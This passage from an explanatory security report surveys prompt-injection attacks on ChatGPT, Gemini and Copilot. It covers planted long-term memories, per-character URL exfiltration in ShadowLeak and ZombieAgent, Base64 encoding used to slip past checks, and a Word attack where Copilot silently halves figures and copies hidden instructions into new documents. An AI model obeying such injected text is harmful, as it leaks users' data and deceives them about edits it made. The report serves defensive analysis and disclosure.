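
OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. That view has some merit, because no software boundary had failed. ChatGPT had permission to save notes, and the text led it to save the wrong ones. Rehberger replied that an outsider who can add to or erase a user's profile has damaged the integrity of stored data, which is a security matter in any other product. His argument seems stronger, since the damage continues in conversations where the outsider's text is no longer present.

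### SpAIware: a note that leaked every later conversation

In June 2024, Rehberger sent OpenAI a more serious demonstration, which combined a planted memory with the image trick that EchoLeak would also use. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the steps. A user of the ChatGPT app for macOS asks it to look at a web page. Hidden instructions on the page make ChatGPT save a note with instructions to include an image from the attacker's server in its answers and to put the conversation into the image's address. ChatGPT loads the note into every later conversation. Each time it answers, the app requests the image, which can be invisible, and the request sends the user's message and ChatGPT's reply to the attacker's log.

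EchoLeak took data that was in the context window when an employee asked one question, whereas with SpAIware the attacker could receive whatever the user discussed in the following weeks or months.

The leak worked because OpenAI had protected only some of its apps. In December 2023 it introduced url_safe, the address check that Zenity later had to get past in AgentFlayer. But each app had to call the check itself, and at first only the web version did, not the iPhone app. In 2024 OpenAI released its macOS and Android apps without it too.

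OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247, and Rehberger presented the attack on 20 September. He had first reported in April 2023 that images could be used to send data out. The fix stopped the app from loading the attacker's image, but a website or document could still make ChatGPT save a memory. Any malicious memory saved before the update would presumably remain and still be loaded, though it could no longer be used to send data out through images. Rehberger advised users to review their saved memories and delete suspicious ones.

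### New instructions from a GitHub page

A planted note can do only what the attacker thought of when writing it. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes a demonstration for the Black Hat Europe conference in which Rehberger removed this limit. The victim asks ChatGPT to read an issue (a public discussion page) on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Text in the issue makes ChatGPT save a note to visit a second issue whenever the user starts a conversation and follow the instructions there. The attacker can then write new instructions there at any time.

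ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had already fetched, so a second visit to the same address would have returned the old instructions. To avoid this, Rehberger put a counter in the note. On each visit, ChatGPT added one to the counter, saved the new value in its memory and opened the issue with that number. Rehberger wrote issues 1, 2, 3 and so on. One instruction changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory. Another had it draw a picture based on the stored notes, which by then were mostly false and described the user as a 102-year-old called Neo who lived in the Matrix.

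The url_safe check accepted GitHub addresses, so ChatGPT could fetch instructions from there, but an attacker could not collect stolen data that way because only Microsoft, which owns GitHub, can read the site's logs. Rehberger instead used Azure Blob's logs to steal data, as Zenity later did in AgentFlayer. He reported the Azure route to OpenAI in early October 2024, ten months before Zenity published its attack, so OpenAI had either left the route open or fixed it incompletely.

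Greshake (2023) had already listed remote control as a threat in *Compromising LLMs*, slides for a security conference, and asked whether it might lead to "LLM botnets". A botnet is a set of hijacked computers that take orders from one attacker. Rehberger calls his demonstration the foundation of one. Many infected accounts could follow the same series of pages, but GitHub could cut them all off by removing those pages, and an attacker would have to lure each victim to the first page.

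### Tenable's attacks through comments and search results

Tenable found that a comment under a blog post could be enough for an attack, so attackers do not need their own website. This makes caution about unfamiliar sites much less useful.

OpenAI tried to isolate ChatGPT's browsing by passing web pages to a second model, SearchGPT, which has no access to the user's memories or conversation. An attacker who hijacked SearchGPT through a hostile page would find nothing private to steal. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes a way around this isolation. The researchers' comment on a web page made SearchGPT end its summary with instructions addressed to ChatGPT. ChatGPT received the summary as part of its own side of the conversation, followed the instructions and saved a memory.

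Tenable asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024 and sent a full report a week later. OpenAI repeatedly referred the researchers to its bug bounty site, which they said they could not use, before an employee confirmed that they had the right address. The researchers asked for updates six times between January and 16 March 2025. Tenable published its advisory, rated medium severity, while the flaw was still unpatched.

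*HackedGPT* combined this technique with six others. In the most convincing zero-click version, the researchers built websites on obscure subjects, including one about a group called the LLM Ninjas. The site showed its instructions only to SearchGPT, so that it would look normal to Bing, which supplies part of ChatGPT's search index. When a user asked ChatGPT who the LLM Ninjas were, SearchGPT read the site and followed the instructions, though the user had not chosen the site or clicked on anything. An attacker would do best with obscure subjects, because a question on a popular one would bring up many competing pages.

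Tenable got data out through bing.com, which url_safe always accepted. Links in Bing's search results go through a tracking address on bing.com before they reach the real site. An attacker cannot add stolen text to such an address, so the researchers had Bing index one page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT then spelled out the data by loading the pages' images in order, one per letter. A planted memory made it do this in every reply. The method is slow but can extract a name or a short code.

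OpenAI fixed some of the seven weaknesses. Tenable did most of its work on the older GPT-4o model and confirmed that several of the attacks still worked with GPT-5. However, its screenshot of the memory leak comes from GPT-4o, so there is weaker evidence that GPT-5 would accept such a note. *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* (TripleHelix, 2026) reports that the researchers behind ZombieAgent, an attack published in January 2026, also stored lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory.

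### Gemini and a question about Einstein

Gemini's restriction on tool calls seems to have covered its memory too, but Rehberger got past it with delayed tool invocation, Embrace The Red reports. The user uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Gemini wrote a normal summary, added a sentence saying what it would save if the user replied with certain words, and then offered to tell the user more. The trigger words included "yes" and "no", so most natural replies would trigger the save. Gemini then stored a false nickname and age for the user, along with the belief that the earth is flat.

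The attack is one-click because it needs the upload. A careful user could have spotted it, since the instruction was readable in the summary and Gemini shows a notice when it saves something. Only Gemini Advanced subscribers had the feature at the time. These points support Google's decision to rate the likelihood as low. Its decision to rate the impact as low is harder to accept, since one false note could affect a user's later decisions without any further sign.

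Google relied heavily on blocking the routes by which stolen data could leave Gemini. Techzine reports that Google restricted how Gemini displays links, then did no more about delayed tool invocation because no known route remained. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an attack that used the browsing tool as a route, making Gemini visit a web address that contained the user's saved information and location. Attackers can therefore steal the contents of an assistant's memory as well as hide instructions there.

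### Copilot's memory

Microsoft added memory to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 and turned it on by default for companies. Rehberger found that a document could make Copilot save notes to its memory and delete them. He used this to make it answer English questions in Mandarin. An attacker could also delete a user's real preferences or erase evidence of the attack.

He then repeated SpAIware on Copilot, using the preview pane that loaded fonts from outside servers. After the user uploaded another biography of Einstein and answered a question about whether the summary was helpful, Copilot's memory held a planted note. It told Copilot that whenever the user mentioned a password or code, it should display the secret in a preview and include it in the font's address. From then on, Embrace The Red reports, pasting a password into any conversation sent it to the attacker.

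OpenAI first blocked the image route and still let strangers write to memory, whereas Microsoft reported the memory attacks as fixed in December 2025, about three months before it closed the font route. Fixing memory first protects against false notes as well as theft. But Rehberger thinks Microsoft's fix consists mainly of further model training and filters on incoming content, which would make the attacks less likely to succeed but not rule them out.

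The consumer version of Copilot had a similar flaw, which Microsoft also reported fixed in December. In a separate demonstration, Copilot in the Edge browser opened a web address containing all its stored notes on the user. Rehberger isn't sure that both weaknesses existed at the same time, so he does not claim a lasting leak there.

In June 2026 Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, disclosed that a malicious web page could make Copilot save a memory when a user chose "Summarise with Copilot". The memory stayed active in the victim's web and work sessions until somebody deleted it, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. Text from a public page could therefore influence Copilot while it was handling company documents. Microsoft fixed this for all customers without requiring them to act, and Måløy confirms in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse,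 Part 3* (2026) that the attack no longer works.

The other report concerns CoSnitch, in Copilot Personal. Varonis says its automatically submitted prompt could write to memory, among other things, though its researchers concentrated on theft. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes a version that starts when Copilot summarises a web page, and relays Varonis's warning that the stored instruction survives a password change and a new login. This complicates a company's cleanup after an attack, because those are the usual first steps and neither clears the memory.

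### What Microsoft changed

*Guarding AI memory*, which Microsoft published in June 2026, draws on cases reported by Rehberger, Måløy and a third researcher, Gal Zror. It describes two checks that run before Microsoft 365 Copilot saves a note. First, classifiers look for injected instructions and remove them. Then a check called Task Adherence compares the call to the memory tool with what the user was trying to do. If Ben, the wholesaler's buyer, asks for a summary of a supplier's brochure, a request to save his passwords in a web address clearly doesn't match that task. An attack is harder to catch when the user answers "yes" to a planted question, because the user then appears to have agreed.

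Task Adherence covers "explicit" memory writes. Microsoft says memory events usually happen apart from the user's interaction with the assistant, but it doesn't say whether Task Adherence applies to notes that Copilot forms in the background. Microsoft gives no figures for how many injections either check catches.

In April 2026, Microsoft's documentation still stated that changes to Copilot's memory left no entry in the audit logs, which Rehberger called indefensible for a feature that was on by default. According to the June post, Copilot now records each update, and companies' security staff can search for them. Tracing a note back to the document that caused it remains a goal.

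One of Microsoft's design principles is to record where each memory came from. The security firm Forcepoint proposes a detailed version, summarised in TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. The software would store each note with its source, a risk score and whether the user confirmed it. Phrases meant to shape future behaviour would raise the score, as would companies or web domains new to the assistant. If a new note contradicted an old one, the software would ask the user. This would preserve information that is otherwise lost when a sentence is copied from a web page into memory, but a plausible claim that contradicted nothing could still get through.

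### Companies that plant recommendations

All the attacks on memory described so far were researchers' demonstrations. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that businesses were trying to advertise by writing to the memory of people's assistants, a practice it calls *AI Recommendation Poisoning*.

The usual tool is a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page, which links to ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude, Perplexity or Grok with a prompt already filled in. The prompt starts with a request for the summary the reader expects, followed by a request to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Some prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy.

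Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to free tools, including CiteMET, a package its promoters market as a way for websites to "build presence in AI memory". A website can add the button just by installing a plugin.

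This is good evidence that people outside research try to plant memories, but much weaker evidence of how often they succeed. Microsoft counted prompts and companies but gives no number for the people who clicked or the assistants that saved the note, and it says that results varied between assistants and over time. The number of companies involved may be a good deal higher than Microsoft's count, because email traffic would miss any button that appeared only on a website.

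Like Reprompt, the technique takes one click, and the prompt runs as though the user had written it, so filters that look for instructions in outside documents may not apply. The technique doesn't copy itself. The company shows each reader the link, and the stored note only affects what that reader's assistant recommends. If Ben forwards his colleague Chloe an answer in which his assistant praises a supplier, the answer contains no instruction for her assistant to remember the praise.

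Microsoft does raise the possibility of a second stage. Many of these sites also carry public comments, and an assistant that has learned to trust a site might give those comments more weight. Combined with Tenable's attack, this could let a stranger benefit from a note that a respectable company planted.

### Why a lasting infection stays in one account

Greshake's 2023 slides listed persistence separately from worming, and later attacks fit that division. They achieved entry and compliance, but the assistant wrote only to a memory that no other user's assistant reads. That falls short of the writing step, and no demonstration made an assistant send the stored instructions to anyone else.

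Tenable's attack comes closest to an injection that copies itself. SearchGPT wrote instructions that ChatGPT then followed, so an injection passed from one model to another inside a commercial product. But both models were serving the same user, and the instructions did not include a command to pass them on.

Memory could still help a prompt that spread another way. The Morris II worm acted only when a search retrieved its email. If Ben's assistant had saved the worm as a memory, it would be present for every email he drafted, on any subject. The memory would have to contain the instruction to copy itself into outgoing mail, and the copy would have to get Chloe's assistant to save it too. Rehberger's counter shows that ChatGPT could store a fairly intricate instruction and carry it out repeatedly. The memory could also be short and fetch the rest of its instructions from a server. The attacker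 could then add a command to send mail once the assistant had a tool for it.

Each of these additions gives the attack another way to fail. Chloe's assistant would have to obey a request to save a note, and Microsoft now checks for such requests. The note would also appear in a list she can read.

A memory shared by several people would be more dangerous than the single-user memories attacked in ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, because a planted note would reach every user without being copied. TechRadar describes MINJA, an academic attack on agents with memory, in which the attacker only types ordinary queries. This can harm somebody else only if both people's conversations feed the same memory. On three models, including GPT-4o-mini, more than 95% of attempts planted a record and more than 70% produced the harmful behaviour. A paper from January 2026 cautions that the researchers obtained those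 rates under idealised conditions.

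## ChatGPT's access to email and the ZombieAgent attack

In EchoLeak and many later attacks, the victim's own browser or app sent out the stolen data by requesting an image whose URL contained it. In September 2025 the security firm Radware published ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT in which OpenAI's servers sent the data out instead. OpenAI had already fixed the flaw. In January 2026 Radware published ZombieAgent, which bypassed the fix, and advertised it as able to spread from one mailbox to the next.

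### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is an agent in ChatGPT that spends five to 30 minutes reading web pages and documents and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* covers users who have turned on both Gmail and web search, which lets the agent read private mail and open web addresses during the same task.

The researchers tested the attack by sending themselves a hostile email, according to Insurance Journal (2025). An attacker can hide the instructions in such an email in white or tiny text. The mailbox also held an HR message with an employee's name and home address. The user asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about a new employee process. The agent read both messages, then opened a web address that pointed to the researchers' server and contained the employee's details.

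Deep Research at first refused a plain request to send personal data to an outside address, and refused again when the email said the user had asked for the transfer. Radware's researchers concluded that they could persuade the model fairly easily that the task was legitimate, but that getting the agent to open a suspicious address was harder because it tended to search the web for the address instead. They questioned the agent about its abilities until they learned the name of the tool that opens pages, and they read the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed to see where each attempt had gone wrong. When the email named the tool and told the agent to keep trying if it had connection trouble, the agent sometimes opened the address but left out the personal data.

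The attack finally worked when the email told the agent to convert the data to Base64 first. Base64 is a standard way of rewriting data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Anyone can reverse it, but the email presented it as a security measure. According to Radware, the model encoded the data before passing the address to the browsing tool, so any check at that stage received only a harmless-looking string.

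Radware says this version worked every time in repeated tests. Its second report, *ShadowLeak* (2025), gives a success rate of about half for a simple instruction and a plain address, and much better results once the email sounded urgent and the address resembled an HR compliance service. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints the first part of the email Radware had published, with the same user request, and gives a lower success rate of 50%. Radware's 100% may be for the more reliable version it sent to OpenAI a day after its first report. Neither company gives the number of runs. Even at 50%, an attacker with two independent tries would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

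The request came from OpenAI's cloud, so a company's web filter or monitoring software had no traffic to inspect. OpenAI's address check for images, url_safe, didn't help either, since Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open. Radware also says the victim has no visual cue. That may be slightly too strong, because an attentive user might have noticed something odd in the sources Deep Research shows, or in the line from the attacker's page that the published email asked it to include in the finished report.

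Radware reported the flaw through the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware told The Record that it had not seen anyone exploit the flaw (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*). The researchers expected the same attack to work through calendars, shared drives and other connectors, but they demonstrated it only with Gmail.

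### One web address for each character

OpenAI's fix stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could no longer write a stolen name into one. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT would open an address only as it had received it and would refuse to add anything to the end, even when instructed to.

ZombieAgent gets around this rule by giving ChatGPT a list of complete web addresses, one for each letter and digit. ChatGPT finds the secret, converts it to lower case, and opens the address for each character in turn, without editing any address.

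Suppose an email to Ben, the wholesaler's buyer, contains the password "leeds7". The attacker's list has a separate address for each character in each position, with positions numbered from 0. ChatGPT requests the six addresses ending in l0, e1, e2, d3, s4 and 75, in that order, and the attacker reads the password from the server's log. Covering every six-character string of lowercase letters and digits takes (26 + 10) × 6 = 216 addresses. Radware's example has ten positions, so its list has 360 addresses.

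The position numbers preserve the order of the characters if the requests arrive out of sequence, and they give the second "e" its own address. Rehberger's GitHub attack needed a counter for a similar reason. If ChatGPT had reused a stored copy of the page, the second request might never have reached the attacker's server.

The attacker gets the information from which six of the 216 addresses ChatGPT opens, so the list itself need not be secret. Six choices among 36 characters can distinguish about 2.2 billion strings, so a rule about the contents of each address doesn't limit what the sequence reveals. Tenable used the same principle when it made ChatGPT spell out data with pages that Bing had indexed. The method is slow, because a page of text would take a couple of thousand requests.

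### Theft, a lasting rule and new victims

Radware describes four attacks built on this method. In the first, the victim has linked Gmail to ChatGPT and asks it to work with their mail. ChatGPT reads the inbox, comes across the attacker's email and leaks the data before it answers. This is zero-click in the same sense as EchoLeak. The researchers also got data out through images in the victim's browser, but found that route less reliable and easier to block.

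The second attack puts the instructions in a file, which the victim has to share with ChatGPT, so it is one-click.

The third attack makes the theft last by using ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory in a chat once it had used a connector there, so an email could not plant a note in memory. It had also blocked ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web address that it found in memory. But ChatGPT could still read memory first and use a connector afterwards.

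Radware planted its notes through a shared file instead of an email. In one note, Radware instructed ChatGPT to find an email with a particular subject line whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in that email. In the other, it instructed ChatGPT to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The prepared addresses stayed in the email, so ChatGPT did not have to open any address from memory. An attacker could presumably change the instructions later by sending another email with the same subject line.

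Radware says this leaked every conversation between the user and ChatGPT. It doesn't explain how the second note could still work, since the first made ChatGPT use a connector and that should have locked memory for the rest of the chat. Perhaps ChatGPT saved the information before it opened the email. The researchers also showed that planted notes could do harm without stealing data. They changed a medical history stored in memory, and ChatGPT then gave harmful advice.

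In the fourth attack, which Radware calls propagation, ChatGPT leaks email addresses from the victim's inbox, and those people then receive the hostile email.

The evidence that ZombieAgent worked is better than for most of these exploits, because Bugcrowd reproduced it on 30 September 2025, four days after Radware's first report. By then Radware had sent an improved version and claimed it succeeded 100% of the time, again without giving the number of runs. Radware's timeline doesn't specify which of the four attacks Bugcrowd reproduced.

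### The December repair, and whether anyone was robbed

OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the report, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that Radware did not explain how the fix worked. According to Punto Informatico's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT no longer opens links from an email unless the user supplied them directly, which would make the attacker's list useless.

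Three weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI described a broader rule in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), which does not name ZombieAgent. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if a web crawler with no access to users' conversations has already seen that exact address in public. Otherwise ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user. Addresses that exist only in an attacker's email would fail this test.

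An attacker might try to get the prepared pages into the crawler's index first, as Tenable did with Bing. OpenAI's stated guarantee covers private data in the address itself, and the address of an indexed page for the letter "e" contains none. The company's March 2026 post describes the same safeguard more broadly, as identifying when information from a conversation is about to reach a third party. To do this reliably, it would also have to detect a suspicious series of ordinary addresses. New ways to leak data from ChatGPT have continued to appear. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a since-patched flaw in ChatGPT's web page preview that leaked chat data despite the restrictions of Lockdown Mode.

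The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public database of AI incidents. Its entry *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* states that "incidents of data theft had already occurred", which may give some readers the impression that criminals used ZombieAgent before OpenAI closed it. The database classes the case as an incident on the grounds that an attacker had actually stolen private information, but it marks both this reasoning and the quoted text as AI-generated.

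Radware's statements contradict this. Pascal Geenens, its vice president of threat intelligence, said in January that the company had not yet seen this type of attack in the wild, according to Security Boulevard's *Radware Discloses ZombieAgent Technique to Compromise AI Agents* (2026). The only thefts Radware describes are its own demonstrations. Software summarising a news story about researchers stealing data could easily have mistaken the demonstration for a real crime. The same database's entry for ShadowLeak, OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), is also AI-generated but is more careful, describing a flaw that "could have" led to harm.

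Geenens's remark in a Radware (2026) press release about a "dangerous blind spot that attackers are already exploiting" is not evidence that ZombieAgent had a victim. He was referring to companies' poor visibility into what AI agents do in general, and the sentence is listed in the release's legal notice as a forward-looking statement.

OpenAI's two posts on these attacks neither mention nor rule out thefts from users through ZombieAgent. Radware has not seen an attack, but that is fairly weak evidence that none happened, since its main point is that the attack leaves no trace on the victim's side. OpenAI is much better placed to check, because its servers would have made the requests, and hundreds of visits to near-identical addresses on one site should stand out in a log. So far, the only support for the claim of real thefts is one machine-written sentence.

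### Who mailed the next victim

In its press release, Radware used a heading about "autonomous propagation" and warned that one email could start a "worm-like" campaign. Mitchell (2026), in *'ZombieAgent' flaw exposes blind spots in ChatGPT AI*, reported "autonomous spread across organisations without user interaction". TechRadar described commands that could use the inbox to spread further, like a worm. Readers of these accounts would probably conclude that ChatGPT emailed the attack to the victim's contacts.

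Radware's technical post describes a different method, in which the hostile email tells ChatGPT to collect a number of addresses from the inbox and leak them to the attacker's server, with a special character marking where each one ends. The server, not ChatGPT, then sends the same email to every address it receives. SecurityWeek's article on ZombieAgent gives the same account.

The confusion began with Radware's threat advisory, *ZombieAgent* (2026), which claims that a compromised agent can forward a similar payload to new targets and "self-propagate". That would be the re-emission that the Morris II experiments showed in a laboratory program. But Radware's technical post, which gives the steps of the attack, contains no example of it and doesn't mention whether ChatGPT could send mail through its Gmail connector. The technical post deserves more weight because the advisory is mostly a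 general warning about AI agents.

Victims could find the difference hard to notice because the attacker's server runs automatically. If Ben's ChatGPT leaks the address of his colleague Chloe, the server emails her within seconds. If her ChatGPT leaks her correspondents' addresses too, the campaign grows without further effort from the attacker. The design also avoids the main weakness of Morris II, which relied on a model to reproduce its payload accurately each time. A mail server sends every victim an exact copy, and the attacker can improve the text during the campaign.

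This design's weakness is that everything passes through the attacker's equipment. Taking down the server would end the campaign, and a mail provider could block the sender. Unless the attacker managed to forge Ben's address, Chloe would receive the email from a stranger, so a filter for outside mail might still catch it. OpenAI's December fix also stopped the spread, because the addresses left by the same route as the stolen data. A prompt that ChatGPT itself mailed to Chloe could have survived that fix, because nothing would have had to go to the attacker.

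Leaking the addresses is slow too. Each character takes one request, as does the end marker, so a 24-character address such as chloe@wholesaler.example takes 25. Ten such addresses would take 250 requests while Ben waits for an answer about his mail. Many addresses in an inbox also belong to newsletters and automatic notices, where no assistant would read the reply.

Radware reports no test with a second victim. Such a test matters less here than it would if a model had to copy the prompt, because the second victim would receive exactly the email that had worked on the first. That email should work again on anyone who has linked Gmail to ChatGPT and asks about their mail. But a second infection would depend only on the first attack's success rate, and would not show that a ChatGPT user's own outgoing mail could infect anyone.

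The technical post doesn't support what the press release implies, that the attack would gain lasting control of each new victim's ChatGPT as it spread. Radware planted its memory notes through a file because ChatGPT couldn't use memory after reading mail through a connector, so a victim who received only the email would get no planted note. The email's instructions could take effect again each time ChatGPT read them, but deleting the email would prevent that.

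ZombieAgent completed the entry and compliance steps in a commercial product, but not the writing step that spread requires, because everything ChatGPT sent out went to the attacker. Nassi and colleagues had already proposed the same scheme for Gemini. Radware went further by including address collection in its attack on ChatGPT, but in both cases the prompt reaches new people only if the attacker emails it to them.

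## Hidden text that Copilot for Word copied into new documents

On 28 July 2026 Håkon Måløy, the Norwegian data scientist who had planted memories in Copilot through a web page, disclosed an attack in which Copilot copies hidden text from one document into another. Hidden text in a Word document makes Microsoft 365 Copilot alter the report it is writing and add the same hidden text to that report. When somebody later gives the report to Copilot as a source, Copilot does the same to the next document. ZombieAgent, by contrast, reached new people only because the attacker's server emailed them. Microsoft had known about Måløy's attack since March and had tried twice to stop it.

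### From a market analysis to two infected reports

Copilot for Word drafts and edits documents using other files as sources. A single draft can draw on up to 20 files, emails or meetings, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026). Word discards colour and font size before it passes a source's text to the language model, so the model receives a paragraph in tiny white type on a white page like any other, even though a human reader can't see it.

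On his blog, En Klype Salt, Måløy imagines an employee downloading a market analysis that contains hidden text from a trusted website that attackers have compromised. The employee uses it as a source for a first-quarter financial report. The hidden text instructs Copilot to change the figures, then to copy the hidden text in full into the new document and conceal it. It presents the copying and concealment as requirements for tracking sources and keeping the report readable. In Måløy's test, Copilot halved every financial figure and appended the full prompt in white, eight-point type, without mentioning either change to the user.

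The prompt has to tell Copilot to hide the copy because Copilot loses the formatting when it reads a document, including the fact that the original text was white. Without that instruction, Copilot would presumably have written the copy in ordinary black type, where the employee could see it. The attack depends on both this loss of formatting and Copilot's ability to apply formatting when it writes. Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) adds that the prompt was in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange structured data. Using JSON instead of prose may have made the copy more accurate by making the model less likely to rephrase the prompt.

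Måløy then tested the infected first-quarter report, which Copilot had helped write inside the company. He attached only that report, leaving out the malicious market analysis, and had Copilot draft a report for the second quarter. Copilot halved the figures in the new draft and appended the prompt again.

When every amount is halved, the totals still add up and the profit margins stay the same. A reader who checks only the arithmetic within the report will find nothing wrong, although anyone who knows the company's real revenue will notice the error. The errors could also compound if the second report repeats the first quarter's revenue for comparison. A true figure of £8 million would appear as £4 million in the first report and could appear as £2 million in the second.

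An attacker who mainly wanted the prompt to spread would do better not to alter the figures, since an obvious error might lead someone to investigate. The prompt could make smaller edits, such as slightly changing the meaning of a summary, or simply copy itself.

Deleting the market analysis doesn't remove the copies. Someone who investigates the second-quarter draft will find among its sources the first-quarter report, which came from a colleague. Måløy suggests that Copilot's documents carry a record of their sources and of the model's edits. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* points out that such a record would help people trace an infection but wouldn't prevent one.

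### A file that Copilot found by itself

The user doesn't have to attach the malicious document. Copilot can choose sources itself using Work IQ, which picks out relevant material from the user's work files. In one of Måløy's tests, Copilot searched the user's OneDrive (Microsoft's online file storage) for material to use in a quarterly report. It found and included the market analysis, which was outside the folder that held the other sources.

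Work IQ still had to select the file as relevant, just as EchoLeak's email had to match the employee's question. A market analysis is a sensible choice for an attacker who expects the victim to write financial reports. Work IQ should select later copies more readily, because last quarter's report is an obvious source for this quarter's.

The file also has to be somewhere Copilot searches. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, Måløy says the attacker needs no access to the victim's account and only has to share a document with them. Sharing is enough if the victim then attaches the document. But the file that Copilot found through its automatic search was in the user's own OneDrive, and it is less clear whether Copilot would also find a document shared by an outsider that the victim had never saved.

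Smith stresses in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* that receiving, previewing or opening the document did nothing in the published tests, because the hidden text has no effect until Copilot reads it. He also says that checking a document by eye is unreliable. Word's Document Inspector, a tool for finding hidden content, detects text with Word's "Hidden" font effect but not white text on a white background. To reveal such text, he advises selecting all the text in a copy of the file and setting its colour to Automatic. That works for a document the user is about to attach. If Work IQ chooses the source during the task, the user may have no reason to inspect the file beforehand and can only check the finished draft.

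### Two repairs in 144 days

Måløy gave Microsoft the steps, videos and exact prompts he had used, and a deadline of 90 days, which he extended twice.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour and starts work on a repair |
| 3 April | Microsoft launches a new version of the editing feature, Edit with Copilot |
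| 9 April | Måløy finds that his original prompt no longer works, gets through with a new one and reports it |
| 8 June | At Microsoft's request, Måløy moves publication to 15 July |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduces the whole chain on GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | The attack still works, and Måløy publishes |

Press accounts describe the April prompt as a rewording of the original, but according to Måløy's timeline it had a new task, which was to change financial figures. The halved figures therefore probably come from the April prompt, which got past Microsoft's first fix, and the original prompt that Microsoft blocked may have done something else. Edit with Copilot, the feature that stopped the original prompt, can also use Work IQ, so it can find a poisoned file without the user's help.

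In July Microsoft relied on a newer model being better at ignoring injected instructions. Måløy needed only a day to modify his prompt so that it worked against a model even newer than the one Microsoft had just installed. Any measures OpenAI took against the self-copying prompts it found while preparing GPT-5.6 did not stop Måløy's prompt. He then offered Microsoft about two more weeks.

Måløy thinks such fixes can't eliminate this class of attack. A model has to read a text to judge whether it is malicious, and by then the text is in the context window and can affect the judgement. He compares this to "asking an interpreter to execute an untrusted program" to find out whether it is safe. A second model that screens the text has the same weakness. According to iTnews, he also argues that a detector able to recognise a sophisticated injection would need to be about as capable as the model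 it protects.

This is a strong argument against relying on a model's judgement, but it doesn't cover every repair. Ordinary code can find white text on a white page without understanding it, and removing that text before the model sees it would defeat the version Måløy published. An attacker could instead put visible text in a long appendix that nobody reads, so this class of attack would survive. Readers would then be able to see each copy, though. Microsoft partly agrees with Måløy. In a June post on AI memory, quoted by The Hacker News, it wrote that "Prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary".

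After publication, Microsoft told The Register, a technology news site, "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher". In the rest of the statement, which TechRadar reprinted, Microsoft said its safeguards block malicious instructions at several points and keep Copilot to the user's request, and that it is continuously strengthening them. It also advised customers to be careful with content from unknown sources and to review what the AI writes.

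That first sentence seems to contradict Måløy, who had reproduced the attack with all current fixes in place. CyberInsider's *Microsoft Copilot for Word vulnerable to self-propagating worm-like attack* (2026) reports that the fixes blocked his original payloads but modified prompts still worked. Microsoft's statement is accurate if "findings" means particular prompts, but misleading if readers take it to mean that the attack no longer works. Microsoft gave no date for a fuller fix.

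*Copilot w Wordzie miał pomagać w tworzeniu dokumentów. Mógł rozsiewać wirusy* (Lis, 2026), dated 18 August, still described the class of attack as unresolved and mentioned no new fix. Lis relied on Måløy's post and a Polish security site rather than his own tests, so his article is weak evidence about how Copilot behaved in August.

The Hacker News searched three public databases, including Microsoft's own, and found neither a CVE number nor a separate Microsoft advisory for the Word attack, so customers who search for the flaw by CVE number will miss it. The publication also notes that Microsoft's injection classifiers may not run in every Copilot feature, and that neither Microsoft nor Måløy has said whether those classifiers detect this payload.

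### How much the tests establish

Microsoft's confirmation in March is the best outside evidence that the attack worked, since the company had the exact prompts and could run them on its own product. But the confirmation came before both fixes, and the evidence that the attack still worked after them comes from Måløy's own tests.

Måløy gives no success rate. Copilot followed the prompt at least once in each configuration he describes, but may have ignored it many more times. This matters more for a self-copying prompt than for one that only steals data. If Copilot reproduced the prompt correctly half the time, only a quarter of two-step chains would succeed. His published example ends with the second copy, so it doesn't show whether a tenth document would still carry working instructions. In the Morris II experiments, copying became less reliable further down the chain.

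No outside researcher appears to have reproduced the attack, which is unsurprising because Måløy has withheld the prompt. The Hacker News and Smith found no report of anyone using it against a real organisation.

### Publishing before a fix

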